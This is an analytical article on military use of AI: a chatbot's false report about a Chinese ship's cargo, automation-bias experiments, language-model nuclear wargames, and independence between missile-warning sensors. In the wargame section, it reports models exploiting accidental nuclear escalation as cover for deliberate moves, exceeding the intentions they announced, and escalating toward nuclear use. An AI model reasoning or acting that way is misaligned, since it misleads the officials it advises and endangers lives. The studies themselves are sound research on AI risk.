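Nobody has explained publicly why the officials rechecked the intelligence. If a rule requires that check before every boarding, the same safeguard should work next time, but it may not if one officer happened to be suspicious.

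### How close it came to war

All four of CNN's sources are anonymous, and the ship's name and the date remain unpublished. CNN could not find out what the cargo really was, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. That distinction may matter little for accuracy, since a former senior official told CNN that the government's internal tools "are mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick", as quoted in The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete’s AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*.

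*Experts warn of AI warfare risk* (Ruberry, 2026) makes clear that the claim that the report "almost started a war" comes from a single source. For a war to start, several more things would have had to go wrong after the boarding. The crew might have resisted or Chinese warships might have intervened, and both governments would then have had to keep fighting instead of settling the matter.

A similar mistake in 1993 ended peacefully. Washington accused a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, and American forces followed it for weeks. An inspection in a Saudi port found no such chemicals, and a furious China demanded an apology. The case shows that false intelligence about a Chinese cargo can arise without AI. However, China had agreed to that inspection. An armed boarding without consent during a war would have been considerably more dangerous.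 It could well have caused a serious crisis, but the evidence does not show that war was close.

### How the claim lost its origin

Someone reading an answer in a chatbot's window knows where it came from and has a reason to be careful. Chip.pl's *Fałszywy raport AI poruszył wojsko. To już nie jest zabawna halucynacja chatbota* (2026) points out that the next reader, who receives it as a standard intelligence report, has less reason to doubt it, because an analyst seems to have examined the evidence and the report arrives through a channel that normally carries reliable information. The article calls this a kind of laundering of authority.

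The second use of AI therefore caused much of the harm, although it added no new error about the cargo. The format made it look as if the finding had been through a process that had largely not taken place. Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune* describes the standard report as a kind of document that military officials trust. They have to trust most of these reports because commanders don't have time to recheck every one personally.

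Writing style can also help an experienced officer recognize a careful colleague's work or notice that an author seems unsure. Morteza Dehghani, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, says in Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* that text from language models "washes away signals about who the author is". Reports from a hesitant analyst and a confident one may therefore sound the same.

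Not knowing that a claim came from a chatbot matters most when the claim is rare and alarming. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one ship in 10,000 carries nuclear-weapon components, and that a chatbot always recognises them but wrongly flags one innocent ship in 1,000. If analysts checked 10,000 ships, they would get one correct warning and about ten false ones, so about one warning in eleven would be right. Suppose also that nine out of ten standard intelligence reports are correct. A commander who saw the warning in a standard report, without knowing its source, would put the chance that the cargo was dangerous at 90%, when it was really about 9%. The chance for the real ship could have been higher, because the analyst may have had other reasons to suspect it.

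A list of sources at the end of the report might not have exposed the problem, because the manifest and the intercepted messages may all have been genuine. The error was in the conclusion the chatbot drew from them. To catch it, a reader would need to know which sentences a machine had inferred, from which documents, and whether a person had checked those sentences against the documents.

In November 1979, officers could quickly reject NORAD's false report because they already had direct feeds from the sensors. Readers of the ship report would have had to look for the original intelligence, and the report gave them little reason to do so.

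### Experiments on automation bias

Unlike the later readers, the analyst knew that the answer came from a chatbot. Experiments on automation bias help explain why someone might accept it anyway.

For their 2024 study *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants could change their answers after seeing advice that they were told came from either a human analyst or an AI system. The researchers also varied whether they described the adviser as highly competent.

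People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among the best informed. If the same holds in the armed forces, a short introduction to chatbots could make some users more credulous. However, the participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, and the AI was a simple adviser that gave a label without reasons.

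Professional experience only partly protects people from being misled by AI. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at all levels of experience chose the right category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right only 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%. This fits the worry of CNN's sources that younger analysts trust AI too readily, but it suggests that senior analysts are at risk too.

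Training specifically about AI did not solve the problem in a 2025 trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues. The 44 doctors, all in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of instruction in using AI. Each worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three cases. Those doctors scored an average of 73% for diagnostic reasoning, against 85% for the others. The trial was small. It also had no untrained group for comparison, so the training may still have reduced the effect.

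Defense One mentions two studies from early 2026 that concern chatbots directly. In the first, Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School gave 1,372 people puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. Some participants could consult an AI assistant, which the researchers had secretly set to be right on some puzzles and wrong on others. In the first of three experiments, participants with the assistant were 25 percentage points more accurate than people working alone when it was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Using it also made participants more confident, even after errors. Paying them for correct answers and giving them feedback did not eliminate the effect.

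The second study, by Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths of Princeton, looked at what happens when a chatbot goes along with its user. The 557 participants tried to work out the hidden rule behind sequences of numbers. An ordinary chatbot tended to supply examples that fitted the rule the participant already had in mind, which made people surer of wrong answers. Those who received examples chosen without regard to their guess found the rule about five times as often. An analyst who already suspects a ship and asks a chatbot whether its cargo could be nuclear may run into the same problem, though nobody has published what the analyst in this case typed.

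These experiments help explain the analyst's mistake, and they suggest that telling people to be careful will not be enough. They don't show how often such mistakes happen in intelligence work, because researchers planted many more errors than a useful tool would make, and real analysts can ask colleagues. But users may check a tool less carefully when it is nearly always right than when it fails in half the test cases.

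The experiments also provide little evidence about the officers who received the report, because the participants knew, or believed, that the advice came from a machine. In a more relevant test, researchers would give officers intelligence reports with planted errors, tell only half of the officers which conclusions came from AI, and count how many in each group checked the original evidence. If telling officers made no difference, disclosure rules would be of little use without a compulsory check.

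### The response in Washington

The Pentagon did not answer CNN's questions. A defence official later neither confirmed nor denied the episode to The Daily Beast, saying that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports or alleged operations and remains committed to "the rigorous verification of all intelligence inputs".

According to Ynetnews, officials told CNN that different parts of the military and the intelligence agencies use different tools under inconsistent instructions, with no single set of rules for checking AI-generated information before it informs an operation. One source said this hallucination was not an isolated case. Veteran intelligence officials, including some who broadly support AI, said the technology puts analysts under pressure to publish faster. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced a strategy to make AI available to about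 three million military and civilian staff and to remove bureaucratic barriers, some of which may have served as checks.

Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked Hegseth and the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, to give inspectors general unrestricted access to investigate. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* quotes their demand for standards ensuring that "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors". No procedure can guarantee that, and human analysts do not meet that standard either. Their request to search for other, undisclosed failures is more useful, because it could show how common these errors are. No inspector general has published any findings on the ship.

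Their letter also cited an American strike in Minab, Iran, where an AI targeting platform had reportedly used outdated location data. The Minab case is weaker evidence against AI. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites former military officials and people familiar with the campaign who blamed human error for the bombing of a school there, which killed more than 150 people. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who once led the Pentagon's AI programme Project Maven, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. His point applies to the ship too, whichever mistake the chatbot made.

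A GAO report published on 14 October, which did not investigate the ship, gives some idea of who might enforce such checks. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) says GAO found that 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI were incomplete in April. The division in charge had filled three of its ten authorised posts, and the council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

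GAO also surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four said their project's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously once it was in use. The sample is small, and some of the projects were at an early stage. The principles come from a memo and are not binding.

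### An error outside the nuclear networks

Keeping nuclear command networks apart from other networks would not have caught this error. The chatbot worked with intelligence databases, the report went out through ordinary military channels, and the planned operation used conventional forces. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that any data entered a nuclear system. Isolation can block a file or an intruder, but a general who has read a false report can still repeat its conclusion inside a secure command centre.

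A year before the ship story appeared, Shanahan (2025) warned of this route in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, written for the magazine Arms Control Today. He argues that the agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi to keep AI out of launch decisions does not address a harder problem. A nuclear launch, he writes, comes at the end of a long process that draws on many systems, most of which nobody would call nuclear, though people often picture it as one decision by a head of state. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems, and far more conventional sensors, networks and intelligence tools feed into them or could do so.

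He sees several ways AI in those surrounding systems could affect a nuclear decision. An error in one program can pass into others that rely on its output. Software agents may act across networks in ways that people struggle to predict. Leaders may not know that AI has shaped their picture of events. Shanahan thought that language models, which seem remote from nuclear weapons, arguably posed a more immediate risk than people assumed. An assessment with no nuclear purpose can feed into a broader one, and then into nuclear planning, without anyone recording that a model wrote part of it.

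The ship episode follows the first half of that path quite closely. An unlabelled AI conclusion reached commanders and set forces in motion against a nuclear-armed state. The case shows that such an error can get through several layers of military staff, which critics of Shanahan's argument might reasonably have doubted in 2025. It is not direct evidence that such an error can alter a nuclear decision, because the second half of the path did not happen.

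The earlier calculation suggests how the remaining steps could go. In it, an alarm was about 1% likely to be real in peacetime and 91% likely in a crisis. Suppose a false intelligence report convinces officers that such a crisis has begun, although the danger of an attack has not changed. If a sensor fault then sets off an alarm, they will think it is 91% likely to be real when the correct figure is still about 1%. This could happen even if the warning network were perfectly isolated and its equipment no worse than before.

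Shanahan proposes that governments map how AI in conventional systems could influence nuclear decisions. He also proposes that American national security leaders require explicit disclosure whenever generative AI contributes to an assessment that supports nuclear options. The disclosure rule would take little effort to follow, but his wording probably would not have covered the ship report, which supported a boarding. A broader rule could cover such reports, but if analysts use AI for nearly everything, nearly every report will carry the same label and readers will stop noticing it.

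The mapping has a similar difficulty, since almost any intelligence could influence a nuclear decision. It might be more practical to start from the military action being considered. Before ordering force against a nuclear-armed state or raising the alert level of nuclear forces, a commander could require someone other than the author to trace the intelligence report's main claim back to the original evidence, without using the same AI tool. In the ship case, officials did roughly this while the aircraft were already in the air. Doing it before take-off would have taken some time, but a ship is slow enough that there was probably time to spare. A missile warning leaves only minutes, so officers would have to rely on whatever checks had been made beforehand.

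## Language models in simulated nuclear crises

The chatbot in the ship case answered a question about cargo, but an officer could ask a similar program how to respond to a missile warning that might be false, or to a missile that might have crossed the border by accident. No public record shows what a model has advised in a real case like these, so the evidence comes from simulated crises.

Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues helped establish the method in 2024 by having language models run invented countries in a wargame. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), most of the models escalated, often suddenly and with no reliable pattern, and in rare cases an arms race ended in nuclear use. Futurism's *Drop 'Em If You Got 'Em*, apparently describing the same study, reports that all five models would go as far as recommending nuclear weapons.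 Both accounts can be true, since each model may have recommended them only rarely.

### Payne's game

Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran a more elaborate version, described in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). In 21 games, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played itself once.

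On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time from an escalation ladder of 30 options, which Payne had numbered from −95 (complete surrender) to 1,000 (a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres). The models saw the descriptions but not the numbers. A side gained territory by choosing a higher rung than its opponent, and a large enough lead won the game.

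Nine games had no deadline except a 40-turn limit. In the other twelve, the scenario set a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at the deadline won.

Payne also built accidents into the simulation. Whenever a model chose a nuclear option, even an announcement, the software might replace it with one that was one to three rungs higher. The chance was 5%, 10% or 15%, depending on whether the model had rated the risk of miscalculation as low, medium or high. The model was told that the escalation was accidental, but its opponent saw only the action. The model could then explain the accident in a public statement or keep quiet.

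### Signals, threats and weapons used

Press reports on this study usually give two figures, 95% and 76%, which measure different things. The paper also contains a second 95% figure that is easy to confuse with the first.

| Rungs reached | What they include | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 125 and above | Announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration, moving them forward, a test explosion, and everything higher | At least one side in every game, both sides in 95% |
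| 450 and above | A nuclear strike on a military target, and everything higher | 95% of games |
| 850 and above | Threatening cities with nuclear attack, and everything higher | 76% of games |
| 1,000 | All-out nuclear attack | Three times |

King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) uses the 95% figure, which does not by itself mean that anyone fired a weapon. The 76% figure also measures threats. OODA Loop's headline, *AIs can't stop recommending nuclear strikes in war game simulations*, goes further and describes the models as recommending strikes, although they were playing the leaders who decide.

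Headlines about strikes have some basis, since Payne says that 95% of games saw tactical nuclear use. But he counts every game that reached rung 450 or above, and two of the higher rungs, 850 and 950, are threats. He mentions three occasions on which a side made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. If those were three separate games and nobody used a nuclear weapon later, the share with real use would fall from 20 of 21 games to 17, or 81%, which is still very high.

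The percentage of games that involved nuclear use is also a poor guide to how often a model would recommend it in a single piece of advice, because each game gave both sides many chances to escalate. Payne lists 28 turns on which a model chose 450 or above and the game continued, out of about 650 choices in the whole tournament. Even if both sides had also chosen 450 or above on the last turn of every game, the total would be 70 choices, or about 11%. As an illustration, if each of two players had a 5% chance of using a nuclear weapon on any turn, regardless of earlier turns, at least one of them would do so in 81% of games lasting 16 turns, which is roughly the average length of these games.

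### After an accident

Accidents occurred in 86% of the games. In the reasoning that Payne quotes, the models mostly treated an accident as something to exploit. Claude wrote that its opponent did not know the escalation was accidental, and that this might provide cover for a deliberate nuclear move. GPT-5.2 wrote that its own accident might convince the other side it was willing to escalate unpredictably. An adviser that reasoned this way after a stray missile launch would give dangerous advice, because the other government needs to hear quickly that nobody ordered an attack. People can also fail to explain an accident promptly, as India did in 2022.

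The games provide less evidence about how the side hit by an accidental strike would react. Pakistan could see that one missile had landed and had not exploded, but a model in Payne's game had no such clues, because an accidental strike looked exactly like a deliberate one. The game therefore cannot show whether a model would recognise an accident when there was evidence of one. Suspicion was also reasonable, because Claude exceeded its announced intention on 60% to 70% of its moves above rung 200, far more often than accidents alone could explain.

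Two of the three all-out nuclear attacks were accidents. In one game GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning (950), and in the other it had chosen several tactical strikes (725) that it described as strictly limited to military targets. The software raised both choices to an all-out attack (1,000). Both games ended on that turn, so the opponent never had to respond.

In Payne's simulation, an accident moved a side up the escalation ladder by at most three rungs, so it could lead to all-out war only from a rung valued at 725 or higher. GPT-5.2 never chose all-out war, but it did choose rungs from which a single accident could cause it. A real AI adviser that would never recommend a launch could still create the same danger by recommending a high alert that leaves little room for error.

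### A warning of a first strike

One scenario was fairly similar to a false alarm. Both models were told that intelligence agencies had high confidence the enemy was in the final stages of preparing a massive nuclear strike, and that whoever struck first would probably survive. Neither model had made a move yet, so both warnings were false when the game began.

The models reacted very differently. Playing against Gemini, Claude opened by returning its forces to their original positions. It noted that confidence in the intelligence was only "moderate with significant gaps" and that acting on flawed information could cause the war it wanted to prevent. The quoted phrase came from its country's background profile, which contradicted the scenario's claim of high confidence. Claude later escalated gradually and won.

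In a game against GPT-5.2, Gemini launched an all-out attack on the fourth turn. By then it had more evidence than the original warning. It cited three turns of final nuclear warnings from GPT-5.2 and a gradual increase in actual nuclear strikes.

So a model can discount an alarming report when its instructions include a reason to doubt it. However, the scenario appeared in only a few games, and the enemy was never really about to attack, so Claude's caution could reflect good judgement about the evidence or a general habit of starting cautiously.

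The effect of deadlines is more worrying for missile warning. GPT-5.2 reached 450 or above in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight with one. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario, and the deadline scenarios also included threats to the state's survival. A deadline removed the option of waiting for another turn, which is also how launch on warning puts pressure on a President, but it did not give the model less time to think.

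### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington and the company Scale AI, used many short questions instead of long simulated games. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, of which 76 concern escalation in a crisis. The rest are divided equally among arms control, other states' nuclear programmes and the decision to acquire nuclear weapons. The researchers inserted different countries and extra sentences into the scenarios to produce 9,514 prompts, and put each prompt to eight American and Chinese models five times.

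The researchers told each model that it was an adviser and had to recommend one option. In the escalation scenarios, the options were no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, and a threat or use of nuclear force. Because there are no correct answers, the researchers measured how often each model chose each option, weighting every scenario equally. Their main figure combines nuclear threats with nuclear use.

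That combined rate ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for Zhipu AI's GLM, and nearly all of it was threats. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended using a nuclear weapon. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so most often, in 1.9% of its answers. Across all models, the combined rate was 31% when they were advising North Korea and 10% for the United States, though some of the gap may reflect the two countries' real policies.

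Both studies tested GPT-5.2. It reached 450 or above in nine of its 14 games in Payne's study, but recommended nuclear use in fewer than one in 10,000 of its benchmark answers. The two measures are not directly comparable because a game contains many decisions, but the contrast suggests that the same model can look reckless or restrained depending on whether it is trying to beat an opponent or answering one question as an adviser.

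The answers were also unstable. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked once would not know that asking again might produce different advice. Asking several times would reveal this, but agreement would not prove the advice sound, because answers from the same model can share the same fault. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often.

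The benchmark provides little evidence about how models handle doubtful warnings. In the researchers' published example, the prompt states as fact that an enemy has destroyed half of a country's nuclear arsenal with conventional strikes. The model also cannot ask for more information, which was the most useful thing an officer could do during the false alarm of November 1979. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

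### Objections to the experiments

Critics can argue that the models were only acting. Payne's profile of one leader called him unpredictable, cunning and dramatic, and Gemini, playing him, wrote that its unpredictability was a tool. But the profile is not the whole explanation, because GPT-5.2 also played that leader in several games, and Payne found no turn on which it presented unpredictability as a strategy. An adviser is also a role, so the better question is whether the role in the experiment resembles the one a military staff would give the model. The role in the benchmark is closer to that than the role in the tournament.

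The rules of Payne's game are a more serious problem, because they rewarded escalation. A threat to destroy cities gained much more territory once someone had used a nuclear weapon, which gave both sides a reason to use one. According to the first-strike scenario, success required "decisive nuclear action". Every game had a winner, even those that ended in an all-out nuclear attack. Payne finds it alarming that no model chose any of the eight concessions on the ladder, and suspects training may be responsible. A simpler explanation is the scoring, under which a side that conceded while its opponent pressed on would lose territory.

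Wording alone may have less influence than this suggests. When Jensen and colleagues added sentences about a threat to national survival and a possible nuclear strike, the rate of nuclear options rose by at most 8.3 percentage points, and the increase was statistically significant for only three of the eight models. However, they also cite a 2026 study by R. Touchent in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. A government that tested a model in one language could not assume the results held in another.

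Neither study has a human comparison group, so neither can show that a model gives worse advice than the officers it would assist. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with people in 2024, using a wargame between the United States and China without nuclear options. According to Jensen and colleagues, the models' responses could be more aggressive than those of national-security experts. Human players also escalated in RAND's game, so it is hard to interpret how often models escalate unless people play the same game.

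Payne says 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions about all his findings. He also expected newer models, which might behave differently, to replace the ones he tested, so the results may soon be out of date.

No state is known to let a language model decide on a nuclear launch, and Payne writes that nobody proposes it. His results should therefore not be read as a forecast of nuclear war, but they still deserve attention because models already help write the assessments that commanders use, as the ship case showed, and people often accept a model's answer when it is wrong. Even without launch authority, a model could do harm by leaving the reasons for doubt out of a warning summary.

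### Testing a model with a false alarm

The most important question here is whether a model doubts a false missile warning when it is also given evidence against it. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues report an experiment that measures this.

Such a test could have correct answers, which the benchmark lacks. Researchers could tell a model how often a detector misses attacks, how often it gives false alarms and how likely an attack is, then compare the model's estimate with the answer from Bayes' rule.

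Researchers could also recreate the conflicting data from the 1979 case. In one version, a computer would report 200 missiles while working satellites and radars detected nothing. In another, the sensors would confirm the attack. A useful adviser would have to tell the two versions apart. The researchers would need to change the names and details so that the models did not recognise the 1979 case. They should also let the model request a specific check, set deadlines at random, and give the same cases to serving officers.

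The test would have to record the model's recommendation as well as its estimate, because stated doubts do not always lead to restraint. In one of Payne's games, Claude wrote that it might be underestimating the risks of further escalation, and on the same turn threatened the enemy's cities with nuclear attack.

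## Keeping missile-detection systems independent of one another

In November 1979, officers could dismiss NORAD's report of a Soviet attack because the fault in NORAD's computers did not affect the data that sensors sent directly to the other command posts. The United States relies on a related principle, called dual phenomenology, to confirm a nuclear attack. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a missile's exhaust, ground radars later detect the missile itself, and officers compare the two. An alarm confirmed by both kinds of sensor is much more likely to be real, provided that no single fault can cause false detections in both.

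### Heat, then radar

According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Regional Ballistic Missile Defense in the Context of Strategic Stability* (2021), prepared by joint committees of American and Russian experts, both countries learned early in the missile age that infrared warnings from space could be false. Each wanted to verify such warnings with a completely different technology, because retaliating by mistake would be so serious.

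*A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control* (Sankaran, 2019) notes that NORAD also checks the satellite and radar results against current intelligence before passing its assessment up the chain of command.

*Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”* (Hayes, 2026) describes a 2011 US Strategic Command instruction, which newer rules may have replaced. The command rated its warning coverage by how well infrared sensors and radars could each watch the areas from which missiles might come. A sensor system scored green if it covered at least 75% of the area and red if it covered less than 25%. The instruction states that the potential for anomalous reports "can never be eliminated". It set a looser standard for short-range missiles aimed at forces abroad, for which commanders tolerated more false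 reports to get the fastest possible warning.

For those regional warnings, the instruction called for "stereo" coverage, in which two infrared satellites watch the same area from different angles. This locates a missile more accurately and helps prevent false detections caused by sunlight, since a reflection that dazzles one satellite may be invisible to the other. The Soviet Union chose a similar remedy after Oko's false alarm in 1983. But both satellites detect heat, so the same hot object may look like a launch to both. Radar would not have that problem, although neither kind of sensor can distinguish an accidental launch like India's from an attack.

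### What a second detector adds

The earlier calculation used invented numbers for a single detector, which caught 99% of attacks and gave a false alarm on one day in 10,000. With a one-in-a-million chance of attack each day, only about 1% of its alarms were real. Now suppose there are two such detectors, and officers treat an alarm as confirmed only when both give one on the same day.

If the detectors fail independently, their probabilities multiply. The chance that both detect an attack is 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98%. Both give a false alarm on the same day only once in 100 million days, so about 99% of the alarms confirmed by both detectors are real.

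Some faults will strike both detectors at once, however. Let p be the daily chance of an attack, d the share of attacks that each detector catches, f each detector's daily false-alarm rate, and c the share of a detector's false alarms that come from a common cause and therefore appear on both. Then, to a close approximation:

P(attack | both report one) = d²p / [d²p + (1 − p)(cf + (1 − c)²f²)]

The term cf covers common-cause failures, and (1 − c)²f² covers two separate faults that happen to coincide.

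| Share of false alarms that strike both detectors | Chance that a confirmed alarm is real | A false alarm on both about once in |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 270,000 years |
| 1% | 49% | 2,700 years |
| 10% | 9% | 270 years |
| 100% | 1% | 27 years |

Separate faults so rarely coincide that common causes account for nearly all false confirmations, even when only 1% of false alarms are shared. Removing only the faults peculiar to one detector therefore helps less than it seems to, because the faults it shares with other detectors remain.

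Requiring both detectors to agree raises missed attacks from 1% to about 2%, because an attack goes unconfirmed if either detector misses it. It also lets an enemy delay retaliation by blinding only one of them. The Cipher Brief's *Inside the $35 Billion Plan to Track Hypersonic Missiles from Space* quotes American auditors who think warning satellites in high, fixed orbits may be particularly vulnerable to new weapons. If the satellites were lost, commanders would have to choose between ignoring every alarm and trusting the radars alone. They would probably trust the radars, losing the protection of a second sensor in the middle of a war.

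Nobody outside the warning system knows the real value of c, and the system's operators would struggle to measure it from major alarms. They would need about 300 false alarms from one detector, with no match on the other, to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of false alarms are shared. At one major false alarm every 27 years, collecting that many would take about 8,000 years.

Minor false alarms are far more common. Sodders (2023) reports in *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* that US Space Force staff track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with about 1,200 false ones for every real one. The staff could collect 300 false infrared tracks in two days and check how many had a matching false track on radar. This would be useful, but it would mostly measure everyday disturbances rather than faults like those of 1979,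 when exercise data entered the live warning system, and 1980, when a chip failed.

### How AI could join the two systems

Saltini and colleagues expect the American military to use AI for sensor fusion (combining data from several sensors) to reduce false positives and confirm threats faster. In a simple version of dual phenomenology, separate programs analyse the infrared and radar data, and someone compares their conclusions. A fusion model can instead take in both feeds and produce one score.

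A single model that reads both infrared and radar data may detect attacks that separate programs would miss. A dim exhaust plume and a weak radar echo might each be too faint to report, but together they could be convincing if their locations and timing are consistent. But one program now interprets both sensors. If it has learned to give too much weight to a pattern in the infrared data, it may report an attack with high confidence while the radar shows nothing. An officer who receives only the model's confidence score cannot tell whether the sensors agreed.

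Separate programs can also lose their independence if one guides the other. The National Academy of Sciences committees note that a second measurement can confirm a detection or cue one by showing a sensor where to look. Cueing helps a radar find a real missile sooner. But suppose that after a satellite alarm, software points a radar at the suspected path and accepts weaker echoes than usual. If the radar then detected a nonexistent missile one time in ten, the 10% row of the table would apply, even though the satellite and the radar shared no equipment.

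Training data can link detection systems in a way that is harder to see. Two companies might build an infrared model and a radar model separately but train both on the same simulated attacks, so any mistake in the simulation would pass to both. Developers might also save effort by using past satellite reports to label old radar tracks as real or false. The radar model would then learn to repeat the satellites' mistakes and could not serve as an independent check on them.

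The Space Force is already bringing warning data together in FORGE, a new ground system. In September 2025, Space Operations Command accepted FORGE's data processing for operational use by one missile-warning squadron. According to Sodders's *Sense, Make Sense, Win*, FORGE processes infrared data from both older generations of American warning satellites and should support a second squadron, which has a "no-fail" mission, by early 2027. Its managers also plan to add data from the early-warning radars. Colonel Stevie Medeiros, one of those managers, said that much of the older data was "stovepiped" in separate systems and that FORGE would process everything centrally.

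There are good reasons to bring infrared and radar data together in FORGE. Separate systems waste information, and the old one cannot handle the data that hundreds of new sensors will produce. But the separation was useful for confirming an attack. If both kinds of data run on the same framework, one bad software update could corrupt both. FORGE is modular, so engineers could still analyse them in separate programs. The radars could also keep their own route to NORAD, which matters more than whether FORGE also receives a copy of their data.

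Communications can make a single detection look like two. According to Hayes, the American system sends the same sensor report over a fast link and over a slower one that is more likely to survive an attack. The receiving software has to recognise the later copy and delete it. If it failed, or if a fusion program received both copies under different track numbers, one satellite's mistake could appear to be independently confirmed.

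The Pentagon's plan to merge intelligence reports with sensor data, described earlier, raises a similar problem. If a lone alarm has a 1% chance of being real, an intelligence report that raises the odds of an attack a hundredfold brings that chance to about 50%. But if the software has already included the report in its score, and an officer who has read the same report adjusts for it again, the officer will put the chance at 99%. The report might also be wrong, like the one about the Chinese ship.

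The Defense Innovation Unit's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, the request to companies for this software, calls for transparent reasoning and a record of data sources. These features would help if the display showed separately what the infrared sensors, radars and intelligence each contributed. They would help much less if an officer had to search for that information during an alarm, or if the alert went to another machine, which the request also allows.

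### Predicting a launch before it happens

The same request calls for software that can find "predictive threat behaviors" that human analysts cannot. A prediction that an enemy is about to launch is hard to confirm by dual phenomenology, because there is not yet any exhaust to detect or missile to track by radar. The software has to rely on indirect signs, such as vehicles leaving a base, unusual radio traffic or fuel deliveries.

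Even when different sensors detect the same military movements, their agreement is weak evidence of an attack. A satellite may photograph missile launchers on the road while a listening post picks up the orders that sent them there. Both correctly show that the launchers have moved, but an exercise would produce the same photograph and the same orders. It would differ from an attack only in intention, which neither sensor can detect, so adding sensors would not remove this common cause of false alarms.

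In November 1983, NATO rehearsed a nuclear war in an exercise called Able Archer, and parts of the Soviet forces went to an unusual level of alert. Sankaran recounts that Leonard Perroots, an American air force general, recommended against raising US readiness in response. A presidential advisory board later called his decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed". A forecasting program that had learned to associate such alerts with preparations for war might well have recommended raising readiness.

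Information from before a launch is safer to use as a reason for doubt. When a Russian missile struck near the Ukrainian city of Dnipro, American officials did not fear a nuclear attack, partly because they had seen no sign of warheads being moved, according to the Gulf Times' *How the US tracks ballistic missile launches*. The New Republic reports a similar claim from officials at Rhombus Power, the forecasting company, who say its software helped calm a crisis between India and Pakistan by identifying activity at Pakistani bases that looked like nuclear preparations but was harmless. The claim comes from the seller and is hard to check, but the use it describes is sensible because a mistake would not by itself start an attack. The absence of visible preparations is less reassuring about submarines, which are at sea and ready to fire.

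Monitoring meant to reduce the risk of war can also raise it, as the Chinese fears about American AI suggest. Shanahan calls the widespread use of AI to track other states' nuclear forces "especially destabilizing".

Under one possible rule, a government could respond to a forecast by pointing more sensors at a suspected launch site or calling the other government, but it could not attack until sensors had detected a launch. It would give up the chance to destroy a missile on the ground. That is a small loss against Russia or China, which have far too many launchers to destroy in time. American planners worried about a few North Korean missiles would find the loss much harder to accept.

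### Using AI to doubt an alarm

The best-documented use of machine learning in missile warning is Northrop Grumman's program for filtering out false infrared tracks. Sodders reports that, in a trial on more than 100,000 tracks, the program could remove 80% of the false ones without discarding any real event. That would cut false tracks from 1,200 to 240 per real one. John Stengel, a director at the company, told C4ISRNET that the need for such filtering is growing because more sensitive sensors produce more false tracks.

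This is a strong result for reducing the staff's workload, but weaker evidence that the program would never discard an attack. If real events were as rare in the trial as in daily work, only about 83 of the 100,000 tracks would have been real events. A program that wrongly discarded 3.5% of real events would still have a one in twenty chance of discarding none of the 83. The developers may have added real launches, but none of those can have been a nuclear attack.

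Agahi also suggests that software could compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of known missiles, or look for signs that a sensor is faulty. The second check is more useful as an independent test, because a sensor's temperature, voltage and error messages are separate evidence from the image it sends, whereas comparing signatures relies on that same image. But a check of the satellite's condition did not help Petrov in 1983, because the satellite was working and the light it detected was real.

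Sankaran wants to go further by building an algorithm that generates arguments, during an apparent attack, that no attack is happening. He would train it on earlier false alarms and have it draw on more than the technical data. He notes that people stopped past crises in a similar way, by proposing another explanation for an alarm, often against procedure.

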